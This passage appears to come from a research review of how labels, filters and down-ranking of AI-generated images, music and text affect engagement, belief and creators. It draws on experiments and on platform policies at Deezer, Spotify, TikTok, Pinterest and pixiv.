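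In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 105 people, nearly all undergraduates, AI-generated images with a short, medium or long label. They found that more detailed labels did not reduce engagement, and advised platforms not to worry that using them would. Every AI-generated image had a label, so the experiment didn't test whether labelling an image reduces likes. It does suggest that a platform that already labels images could explain more without losing much engagement. Clearer wording might even help, since Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that ambiguous labels caused discomfort that led people to avoid the content.

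The literature review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites two studies with more relevant null results, both based on self-reports rather than observed behavior. In one, labels that only disclosed AI origin had little effect on people's intention to engage, and in the other, the presence of a label did not significantly change the engagement people reported.

Small experiments can also miss a real penalty. With 200 people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/200)). If the true difference is half that size, the experiment will usually find no significant effect, which readers can easily mistake for evidence that the label has no effect.

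Results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, had 250 people rate pictures on a scale and 102 people choose between two pictures. The choices showed a preference for human art that did not appear reliably in the ratings. A social media feed falls between the two designs, since people see posts one at a time but can compare each with the last.

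### The same picture under two labels

In art experiments, researchers can show everyone the same picture and tell some people that a human made it and others that AI did. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six such experiments with 2,965 people in total. In the first, 119 people each rated 28 images, with a random half labelled as AI-made and the rest as human-made. More than 70 per cent said they could not have told the two groups apart without the labels.

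| What people rated | Average loss in rating under the AI label | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| How expensive it looked | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Skill | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Colourfulness | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Emotion | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Liking | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| How inspiring it was | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Brightness | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| All combined | 0.18 | 0.51 |

The combined Cohen's d of 0.51 is medium by convention, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Here d is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of that loss across people, so 0.51 means that people marked down works labeled as AI fairly consistently, even though the average loss was only 0.18 points.

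People thought the AI-labelled pictures were worth less and took less skill, but they liked them only slightly less. A label could therefore hurt an artist's prices much more than their likes. A buyer who pays for skill and labour can reasonably pay less for a picture that took neither, but it is harder to justify seeing the same picture as less colourful because of its label.

That second kind of bias largely disappeared when people did not see both labels. In another experiment, Horton and colleagues showed 415 people images that were all labelled as AI, had no labels, or came from an undisclosed mixture of human and AI sources. People still judged the AI-labelled images less expensive and less skilful than the unlabelled ones, but many of the other differences were no longer significant. They were also less likely to call the AI-labelled images art, though 87 per cent of those who saw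 them thought the vast majority were art.

Seeing both labels can also help human artists. In an experiment with 789 people, participants judged the same human-labelled painting more creative when it followed an AI-labelled painting than when it followed another human-labelled one. Labels might therefore raise the standing of human work on a site that mixes it with AI pictures, while putting the AI pictures in a separate section would remove that comparison. However, nobody in these experiments was browsing an art site.

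Other studies mostly agree about which qualities people rate lower when art is labelled as AI-made. *Defending humankind*, based on four experiments with 1,708 people, reports that an AI label made the same artwork seem less creative and therefore less awe-inspiring. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of many experiments. The drop in ratings was moderate for judgements of meaning, which include skill and creativity, and small for feelings, which include liking and beauty. It was also small for basic perceptions such as colour, but only six studies had measured those.

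De Rooij found too much variation in the bias to treat it as a fixed human reaction. It was stronger among older people, and stronger in online studies than in laboratories and galleries, according to Dolan (2026) in *Bias against AI art is so deep*. Many of the experiments presented AI as an artist working alone, which De Rooij thinks may provoke stronger reactions than the way artists actually use it. The size of the penalty for AI-assisted work is therefore less certain. Horton and colleagues found that people valued collaborations between a human and AI less than human work but more than work by AI alone.

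### Whether the penalty is fading

De Rooij's analysis covers experiments published up to September 2024, and people have seen much more AI-generated content since then. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed two decades of experiments, with 76,142 participants, on how consumers respond to AI of all kinds. They argue that resistance to AI is changing rapidly, depends on context and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

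For creative writing, however, the evidence of a penalty has become stronger. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, reported that disclosure had no meaningful effect on people's ratings of short stories but lowered their ratings of emotionally evocative first-person poems. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, the same researchers later reported 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people, and consistently found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped to write it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business. The researchers leave open whether the penalty will last.

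*Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (East Carolina University, 2026) also reports that consumers still value visual art made by people more than AI art. The weaker bias among younger people could mean that the penalty will fade as they replace older audiences, but people may also become less tolerant of AI art as they age. Experiments at a single point in time can't distinguish these possibilities.

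The penalty also depends on people knowing or suspecting that AI was involved. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which people guessed whether a human or AI had made each of 50 unlabelled pictures, then named a favourite. The 9,152 people in the analysis were 22.1 percentage points more likely to credit a picture to a human if it was their favourite. This was true of both AI-generated and human-made pictures. Even among those who most disliked AI art, 37 per cent chose an AI-generated favourite that they thought a human had made.

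These people may have liked the pictures because they thought a human had made them, or assumed a human had made them because they liked them. The test can't separate these explanations, as an experiment with randomly assigned labels could. But the result shows how an unlabelled AI picture can escape the penalty and even be credited as human work.

### Separating the label from the post

Comparing the likes on labelled and unlabelled posts doesn't reliably measure the penalty from an AI label, because the posts also differ in other ways. AI-generated posts may cover different subjects or come from accounts with fewer followers, and creators who declare their AI use may differ from those who don't.

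Suppose a creator's handmade posts average 1,000 likes and her AI-generated ones average 900. TikTok then requires her to label the AI-generated posts, and their average falls to 837 while the handmade posts stay at 1,000. Her labelled posts now get 16 per cent fewer likes than her unlabelled ones, but labelling reduced their likes by only 7 per cent, and the rest of the gap existed before the labels.

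Comparing posts before and after the policy, as Carney and colleagues did, is therefore much better than comparing labelled with unlabelled posts. It can still mislead if creators change what they post or if audiences turn against AI for other reasons at the same time. For instance, if creators declare AI use on their weaker posts but not their best ones, the label will look more harmful than it is. The experiments avoid these problems by assigning the label at random, but not in a real feed. Both methods point to a penalty, though neither is enough alone.

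An experiment on a live platform could combine their strengths. The closest example is *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, a randomised field experiment with over 1.8 million consumers. Disclosing that an influencer was AI-generated reduced link clicks and three-second video plays, especially when the influencer looked highly realistic. A follow-up online experiment pointed to violated expectations as the cause. The negative effect reversed among people with previous experience of virtual influencers, which suggests that the penalty partly reflects surprise. The experiment tested marketing with invented people, so a photographer who labels one AI-generated picture may get a different response.

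Deng and Qian (2026), in *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, registered a trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They planned to show 1,000 users answers on 40 topics, divided into five groups: unlabelled human answers, unlabelled AI answers, AI answers with a plain label, AI answers revised by a person and labelled as such, and AI answers labelled as having sources. Comparing the unlabelled AI answers with the human ones shows the effect of AI content without a label, and comparing them with the plainly labelled AI answers shows the effect of the label alone. The last two groups are harder to interpret because the answers change along with the labels.

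The trial would measure real clicks, likes, comments and saves, but only on new accounts with no followers. If Carney and colleagues are right that labels weaken people's bond with the creator, the effect may not show up here, because people would have almost no bond with these accounts to begin with. The trial could then find a small drop in engagement even if labels cause a large drop for popular creators.

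A platform could run a better test by showing viewers the same posts from established creators, with a label for only a random half of the viewers. If 4 per cent of people normally like a post and the label reduces that by 7 per cent, to 3.72 per cent, the platform would need about 74,000 viewers in each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Most university experiments could not come close to that number, but TikTok or Instagram could reach it easily.

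Such a test would still miss what happens when every viewer sees the label. Many platforms use early likes to decide how widely to recommend a post, so a 7 per cent fall in likes per viewer could lead to fewer viewers and a much larger fall in total likes. To measure this, the platform would have to randomise whole posts, so that each one was labelled for all its viewers or for none. It would also have to randomise creators and follow them for months to learn whether the penalty makes them use less AI or hide their use of it.

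## How AI labels change belief in labelled and unlabelled posts

Suppose someone posts an AI-generated picture of a woman at a market stall with the caption "Bread prices here have doubled since January". An AI label shows readers that the picture isn't a photograph, but the caption may still be true. Experiments suggest that the label will lead some readers to doubt the caption anyway, and that some will trust the next post slightly more because it has no label.

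Pictures affect belief because people treat them as evidence. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo (2025) found that people believed false headlines more when the AI-generated image beside them looked realistic and seemed to prove the story.

### Labels about origin and labels about harm

A process label, such as "AI-generated", states how a post was made. A harm label warns that a post may mislead, however it was made. An AI-generated painting of a dragon could get only a process label, while a photograph doctored by hand could get only a harm label.

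*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds in two preregistered experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as AI-generated and misleading. People said how likely they were to share or respond to the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its main claim.

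In the first experiment, 3,223 people saw the post either without a label or labelled "AI-Generated", "Artificial", "Manipulated" or "False". In the second, the labels could describe the image as AI-generated or as edited or digitally altered, warn that it could mislead people, or do both. The 4,356 participants saw one of these labels or none.

Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27, though the difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" could be due to chance. A fall of 0.14 is small and would move an average person to about the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. The largest fall, 0.34, was in the second experiment, from the label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled.

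However, the plain "AI-generated" label did not reliably change people's willingness to share the post in either experiment, whereas the three labels in the first experiment that didn't mention AI all reduced it. People share things for reasons other than believing them, such as finding them funny. A platform therefore can't count on a process label to slow the spread of a fake.

Participants also inferred more from the process label than it stated. On average, they said every label, including "AI-generated", had at least somewhat helped them understand whether the content was true. This inference was correct here because every post was misleading, so the experiments can't show how people respond to the labels on true posts.

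Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found no difference between the effects of "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels on the perceived authenticity of AI images among 877 German Instagram users. "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, and "Misleading" by 0.093. But the small print under "Misleading" also said that the post contained AI-generated media, so both groups were told about the use of AI.

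### True claims with AI labels

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,861 British adults. They came from a panel recruited by randomly sampling postal addresses, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels used in most such research. In mid-2024, participants read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the report.

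The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4 per cent of the scale's range. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy and general worry about online misinformation barely changed, and those differences could easily be due to chance. Views on welfare probably rest on political convictions that one label can't change.

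Half the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The researchers expected the explanation to strengthen the label's effect, but it weakened it. Their figures imply that the label lowered accuracy ratings by about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Some of the drop may therefore have come from unfamiliarity, since about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The same label might have a smaller effect now if people are more familiar with the technology.

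Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that AI labels did not significantly lower judgements of accuracy. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies and told some that an expert AI model had written them, and others that a human policy expert had. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that either, even though 92 per cent of those who saw a label believed it. The accuracy result may differ from the British one because an "expert AI model" sounds more reliable than ChatGPT, or because a sample of this size could miss a penalty as small as the British one. The two experiments agree on policy views.

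Neither experiment can show whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones, because that requires testing true and false claims, each with AI and non-AI pictures. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations. Its 1,354 participants, from the United States and the EU, each judged 24 posts, six of each type. The posts with AI pictures included a false claim that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham and a true one about Lady Gaga appearing in a television series.

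One group saw no labels, and a second saw a label on every AI picture. The last group saw labels that were wrong for a third of the pictures. Half the claims shown with each kind of picture were true, so a label gave no information about whether a claim was true, and an ideal reader would have ignored it. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the one that didn't.

| Type of post | Belief in the claim when labels were in use | Effect on accuracy |
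|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | Lower | Better |
| True claim, AI picture | Lower | Worse |
| False claim, human-made picture | Higher | Worse |
| True claim, human-made picture | No clear change | No clear change |

Participants apparently took a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true. The effects were small. They correctly rejected a false claim with an AI picture 84.9 per cent of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1 per cent of the time when it didn't.

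Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers measured this with a score from signal detection theory, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. A person who can't tell true from false scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Given how sceptical the participants were in general, these scores correspond to accepting about 41 per cent of true claims and 24 per cent of false ones without labels, and about 40 and 25 per cent with them.

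The result depends partly on the mix of posts. The researchers found too few true claims with AI pictures on fact-checking sites, so they created some by rewriting the captions of false ones. If realistic AI pictures in real feeds accompany false claims more often than photographs do, treating the label as a warning is crude but sensible. It becomes less sensible as honest publishers use more AI pictures.

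In two survey experiments with 11,044 people in total, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling AI images reduced belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. In Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong's experiments with political images (*It Works When It Works*, 2025), however, labels changed what people thought about who or what had made the picture but not how true they thought it was. An experiment with more than 400 people, reported by The Debrief, found that an AI label made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible. The finding about false posts conflicts with the other experiments and comes from the smallest sample among them.

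### Deepfakes that persuade after a warning

A deepfake video may still influence people who believe a warning that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake in which a fictional local official, secretly filmed in a bar, admits taking a bribe. Participants then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". For comparison, some watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. These are the averages from the second of three experiments, which had 275 participants.

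| What people saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Deepfake without a warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake after a warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake after a warning that this video was one | 0.62 |
| Video with the confession drowned out | −0.29 |

The specific warning removed a little under two thirds of the video's effect. The rest remained even among people who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake. A false warning also weakened real evidence. The average rating was 2.18 among people who saw a genuine recording of the confession without a warning and 1.29 among those told beforehand that it was a deepfake. Each of these groups had only about 40 people, and a similar drop in the third experiment could be due to chance.

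Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another explanation for why participants judged the official guilty. He was fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Some may have assumed that the story included a confession for a reason, and called him guilty without treating the deepfake as evidence. In real life, people would usually know more about the person and have less reason to go along with a story's premise.

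Altered videos of politicians damaged their reputations even though viewers rated the videos far less believable than genuine articles, according to PsyPost's *deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. Giving people more reasons for doubt may not help either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports that when a fake witness accused someone of a crime, attacking the witness's credibility as well did not make a warning more effective.

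### The chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made

Labels also affect posts that don't have them. Implied authenticity is the inference that a post without an AI label was made by a person or shows something real. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the concern that labelling some media could falsely imply that the rest is not manipulated.

Simple arithmetic shows how much a missing label should reassure a reader. Let *p* be the share of posts that are AI-made and *c* the label coverage, the share of those AI-made posts that carry a label. Assume that no human-made post gets a label by mistake. Labelled posts then make up *pc* of the feed, which leaves 1 − *pc* without a label. The unlabelled AI-made posts make up *p*(1 − *c*) of the feed. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made:

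*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

The table applies this to 1,000 posts, 300 of them AI-made. Two of the coverage figures come from the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who found that platforms had labelled 33 per cent of the deepfakes that experts identified and 61 per cent of the researchers' own test uploads.

| Label coverage | Unlabelled AI-made posts | All unlabelled posts | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made |
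|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 33% | 201 | 901 | 22% |
| 61% | 117 | 817 | 14% |
| 90% | 30 | 730 | 4% |

At 33 per cent coverage, a missing label is therefore weak evidence of human work, as is a missing watermark. Coverage has to reach 59 per cent to halve the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made, from 30 to 15 per cent. Growth in AI-made content can also offset the effect of labelling. If the AI-made share rises from 30 to 40 per cent while coverage rises from zero to a third, the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made increases slightly, from 30 to 31 per cent.

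The formula treats all AI-made posts as equally likely to be labelled, but someone who wants to deceive people has a reason to avoid a label. Suppose that 20 of the 300 AI-made posts are deceptive and 280 are harmless, and that the platform labels 252 of the harmless posts but only four of the deceptive ones. It has then labelled 85 per cent of AI-made posts. Because most of the labelled posts are harmless, deceptive fakes make up 16 of the 744 unlabelled posts, or 2.2 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of the whole feed. Fakes become more concentrated among unlabelled posts whenever the platform labels a smaller share of deceptive fakes than of all posts.

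### What readers infer from a missing label

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested implied authenticity by showing participants 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In the groups with labels, three of the six AI images were labelled. People in these groups rated the unlabelled images 0.019 higher for authenticity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than people who saw no labels. This increase was about a fifth the size of the labels' direct effect.

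The increase in trust in unlabelled images was also smaller than the proportion of AI-made images would justify. In the groups with labels, three of the nine unlabelled posts were AI-made, so the chance that an unlabelled image was AI-made fell from 50 to 33 per cent. A reader who knew this should have become considerably more trusting of unlabelled images. The comparison is rough because the participants didn't know the proportions and their ratings weren't probabilities, but nothing here suggests that they trusted unlabelled images too readily.

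Ideally, the extra trust would go to the real photographs. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and only the first was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to establish that the two increases differ.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Sanderson and colleagues found a total effect close to zero, which they attribute to two opposing reactions. Seeing labels made unlabelled AI images shown later seem more authentic, but it also made people more suspicious of images in general.

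Readers make a clearer mistake when they judge whether a claim is true by where its picture came from. A missing label is some evidence that a picture isn't AI-generated, but in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues it was no evidence that the claim was true. People still believed more of the false claims that came with human-made pictures. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed the platform was labelling falsehoods, or that the labels drew their attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph.

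All these effects could be weaker in a real feed, where labels are easy to overlook. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Participants were later poor at remembering where the picture had come from.

### When partial labelling is better than none

A few people in focus groups held by Höltervennhoff and colleagues argued that imperfect labels are still better than doing nothing. The figures from Pawelczyk and colleagues allow a rough test. A label lowers the perceived authenticity of an AI image by 0.091, and the presence of labels elsewhere raises that of an unlabelled one by 0.019. The average change across all AI images is therefore

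−0.091*c* + 0.019(1 − *c*)

The average change in belief is zero when coverage is 0.019 / 0.110, or about 17 per cent. Above that, labelling makes people less likely, on average, to believe AI images are real. At 33 per cent coverage, the average fall is 0.017. The break-even point could be anywhere from about 6 to 25 per cent, given the margin of error on the spillover. The calculation also assumes that the spillover is the same at every level of coverage, although the experiment tested only 50 per cent.

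The argument for partial labelling therefore holds if the aim is to stop people believing AI fakes and the platform labels enough of them. The relevant measure is the share of deceptive posts that get labels. In the earlier example, the platform labelled 85 per cent of AI-made posts but only 20 per cent of the deceptive ones, so belief in the deceptive ones would barely fall, by 0.003. If the platform labelled only one in ten of them, labelling would make people slightly more likely to believe them.

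The argument is weaker on a feed with many real photographs under false captions. AI labels don't apply to those photographs, so even a platform that labelled every AI image perfectly could lead people to trust an old photograph of a flood presented as yesterday's. Labelling also does more harm where many true posts have AI illustrations, as on a science page that uses generated diagrams.

A platform could reduce some of this harm by explaining that its label describes only how a picture was made. It could also put harm labels on misleading posts, whatever their origin, but someone would then have to check the claims, which is slower and more contentious than reading a file's metadata.

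Platforms could also mark some authentic posts, so that a missing label no longer looks like approval. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment on fact-checking in which "Verified" tags on some headlines removed the extra trust people placed in headlines without a warning. YouTube already shows a "Captured with a camera" notice on some videos whose provenance data support it. The researchers in these experiments did not test such a notice alongside AI labels, and it would not show whether a post's caption is accurate.

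## Filters, lower ranking and separate feeds

Filters, lower ranking and separate feeds, unlike labels, change how likely viewers are to come across a post. Anyone with a link can still open it.

People on a music service may find a song by searching for it, hearing it in a staff-made playlist, or getting it from an algorithm that chooses the next track. The service can exclude a song from one of these and keep it in the others. Exclusion from the algorithm's recommendations hurts unknown musicians most, because people don't search for names they have never heard.

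### Defaults and options

A platform can hide AI-generated content by default or only for users who switch on a filter. Suppose 20 per cent of the posts in a feed are AI-generated and the filter hides all of them. If the filter is off by default and 5 per cent of users switch it on, the average share of AI-generated posts in users' feeds falls from 20 to 19 per cent. If it is on by default and 5 per cent switch it off, the average falls to 1 per cent.

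An optional setting helps the people who care about it more than the average suggests, since the 5 per cent who switched it on get the feed they wanted. But the setting does little for an illustrator or musician who competes with AI-generated work, because most of the audience never changed it.

In August 2026, Spotify announced that it would keep "AI Personas" out of its editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default. These are artist profiles whose name and pictures appear to present a realistic person who doesn't exist. Spotify can still recommend a persona's music to listeners who follow it. The rule concerns the artist's public identity, not how the music was made, so it would not affect a real singer who releases AI-generated songs under her own name.

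Spotify asks the people behind these profiles to declare them, but it stops recommending declared personas just as it does those its reviewers catch. Listeners who tap the badge can see whether the artist volunteered the information, but that is a small reward for losing a main route to new listeners.

### Deezer's exclusion from recommendations

Deezer is the best-documented case. It was already keeping fully AI-generated tracks out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists when it began tagging albums on 20 June 2025, according to Deezer (2025). Listeners could still find the tracks by searching. By August 2026, the company had kept more than 42 million tracks out of its recommendations, Wendel reports.

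Deezer tags a whole album if it detects at least one fully AI-generated track on it, but excludes only the detected tracks from recommendations, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). A band with one detected track on a ten-track album would therefore have the whole album tagged but lose recommendations for only that track.

Deezer has published figures at several points since then.

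| Time of report | AI-generated tracks arriving per day | Share of all deliveries | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 20,000 | 18% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | about 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| July 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes AI tracks' low share of streams to the exclusion, which it says is "drastically limiting their organic reach". The exclusion probably reduces listening, but these figures can't show by how much.

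Comparing deliveries with streams is misleading because deliveries are the tracks that arrived that day, while streams cover the whole catalogue, including decades of popular recordings. Even if Deezer recommended AI-generated tracks like any others and listeners didn't care how they were made, AI-generated tracks that made up half of deliveries would not make up half of streams.

Deezer believes that most people who upload fully AI-generated tracks do so to commit fraud, by having bots play the tracks and collecting the royalties. It judged up to 85 per cent of these tracks' streams fraudulent in 2025, depending on the month, compared with 8 per cent across the whole catalogue (Deezer, 2026). Bots play whatever their operators choose, so removing a track from recommendations doesn't stop them from playing it.

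If 85 per cent of the streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, real people's listening to those tracks would make up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. The same calculation for June 2025, when Deezer put the fraudulent share at up to 70 per cent, gives 0.15 per cent. Real listening as a share of all streams would then have stayed level or as much as tripled, while daily uploads more than quadrupled. Both fraud rates are maximums, so the share of real listening may have been higher at either time.

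The total share of streams also rose under the same policy, from about 0.5 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent. The share might have risen further without the exclusion, so the increase doesn't show that the exclusion failed.

Apple Music offers a rough comparison. In April 2026, its vice-president Oliver Schusser said that more than a third of the tracks delivered to it were "100% AI" but accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. Apple was then relying on record labels and distributors to declare AI use, and did not announce a public "Made With AI" label until that summer. If Apple was recommending AI-generated tracks normally, its figure would suggest that few people listen to them even when they aren't excluded from recommendations. But Apple may also have been limiting how often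 it recommended them, and it is unclear whether its figure includes fraudulent streams.

People may also not want much of this music. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that listeners like it less and less. Deezer's tag could make them like it even less, given the disclosure penalty in other media. The tag and the exclusion have operated together since June 2025, so their effects are hard to separate.

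Deezer could settle much of this by letting a random 1 per cent of the tracks it detects as AI-generated back into recommendations for a few months, then comparing their genuine streams with those of the tracks it still excluded. A before-and-after comparison would be much weaker, because Deezer has excluded AI-generated tracks for most of the time it has been able to detect them.

Deezer also has a commercial interest in these figures. It has sold its detector to other companies since January 2026, and Billboard uses it to identify AI-generated tracks in its charts. Other services have more reason to buy the detector if they believe that AI-generated music is arriving in large volumes and that Deezer's methods limit its spread. The figures may well be right, but Deezer produced nearly all of them and outsiders can't easily check them.

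In June 2026, Deezer reported that 43 per cent of people who switched to it from other services already had AI-generated tracks in their playlists. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, gives nearly 57 per cent for the more than 53,000 people who joined in October. These figures count anyone with at least one such track, so they can be high even though AI-generated music makes up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. If each person had 500 tracks and the AI-generated ones were scattered at random, an AI share of 0.17 per cent would put at least one in 57 per cent of collections.

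### Royalties and removals

Deezer says its exclusion of AI-generated tracks protects artists' income as well as listeners. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists in proportion to their share of all streams, as Michigan Public explains, so every stream of an AI-generated track slightly reduces everyone else's share.

Suppose such a service has €100 million to pay out and AI-generated tracks get 2 per cent of streams, which would earn them €2 million. If 85 per cent of those streams are fraudulent and the service refuses to pay for them, the tracks earn about €300,000. Lower ranking can reduce only that smaller sum, because it affects only real listeners. In this example, most of the protection comes from a rule against fraud, which Deezer also applies to manipulated streams of human-made music.

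In June 2026, Tidal set out a policy of tagging tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated and paying no royalties on them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge*. An honest musician with real fans whose tracks were tagged would lose far more under this policy than under a rule against fraudulent streams.

In July 2026, Deezer went beyond lower ranking and announced that it would take down AI-generated tracks that were used for streaming fraud or that nobody had streamed for at least six months. The six-month rule makes exclusion from recommendations more severe, because a track by an unknown uploader has little chance of attracting a listener without them, and Deezer can then delete it.

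Deleting tracks with no streams will save storage and tidy search results, but it can't lower AI-generated music's share of streams. If that share falls in 2027, removing fraudulent tracks would be a more likely cause.

In October, Deezer also announced a switch, due before the end of 2026, that will let users remove AI-generated tracks and albums, and the artists behind them, from their search results. Wendel cites user demand as the reason, and 41 per cent of streaming users in Deezer's latest survey said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. The share who find and use the switch could be much smaller.

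### Controls on pixiv, TikTok and Pinterest

Art and video platforms mostly leave the choice to users. pixiv combines a default, its separate ranking, with an option, its filter.

| Service | What happens if the user does nothing | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Detected tracks stay out of recommendations and editorial playlists | Hide AI-generated music from search (due by the end of 2026) |
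| Spotify | AI personas stay out of recommendations and editorial playlists | Follow a persona to have its music recommended |
| pixiv | AI-generated pictures appear in search but have their own ranking | See fewer of them |
| TikTok | AI-generated videos appear in the main feed | See fewer or more of them |
| Pinterest | AI-generated images appear in recommendations | See fewer in chosen categories |

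pixiv's label, filter and separate ranking all depend on the same box that the uploader ticks. If someone leaves it blank and no moderator notices, the picture appears without a label, gets past the filter and competes with hand-drawn work in the main ranking. The uploader has an obvious reason to leave it blank, because the main ranking is where a picture can win the most attention.

In November 2025, TikTok added a slider for AI-generated videos to its Manage Topics menu, next to sliders for subjects such as dance and sports. Users can choose to see more or fewer of these videos, but TechRepublic's *New TikTok Features Let Users Decide How Much AI Fills Their Feed* (2025) notes that they can't remove them completely.

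To reach TikTok's AI content slider, a user has to tap through the profile page, the main menu, "Settings & privacy", "Content & display", "Content preferences" and "Manage topics", according to Make Tech Easier's *Reduce AI Content in Your TikTok Feed Using the New Slider Tool*. Someone who has never heard of the slider is unlikely to come across it.

On 16 October 2025, Pinterest introduced a control that lets users see fewer AI-generated images in categories they choose, at first beauty, art, fashion and home decor. PPC Land's *Pinterest introduces new controls for AI generated content in feeds* says that Pinterest started with these categories because people are especially likely to generate or modify such images with AI. Users select the categories under "refine your recommendations" in the settings.

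TikTok and Pinterest don't appear to have published how many people use their controls. The nearest thing to evidence is pixiv's complaint in 2023 that many of its users didn't know about its filter, which suggests that use can be low even on a site where people care a lot about who made a picture. All three companies could easily publish the figure, and without it outsiders can't tell whether these controls noticeably change what people see.

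The controls also work only on content that the platform has identified. TikTok's slider relies on Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' labels, and eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* notes that a video can lose its label when someone downloads and re-uploads it. A filter therefore misses the same AI-generated posts that labels miss, which made up 14 per cent of unlabelled posts in the earlier example with 61 per cent coverage. Users who think they have filtered out AI content might be more easily fooled by the AI-generated posts that remain, though the experiments on implied authenticity tested labels, not filters.

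When a platform mistakenly labels an illustrator's drawing as AI-generated, the illustrator can still protest under the picture, and viewers can judge for themselves. A filter that makes the same mistake hides the drawing from the people looking for human work, and they never learn that it exists. 404 Media's *Pinterest is drowning in a sea of AI slop and auto moderation* describes an artist, Zakuga, who was fighting to get an "AI modified" label removed from her own work. The same article reports that users spend a lot of time training Pinterest's algorithm to stop showing them AI-generated images.

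Deezer's default has this problem too, and each mistake has a larger effect because a song wrongly flagged as AI-generated is no longer recommended to any listener. The policy therefore depends on Deezer's very low published error rate.

### Feeds made only for AI video

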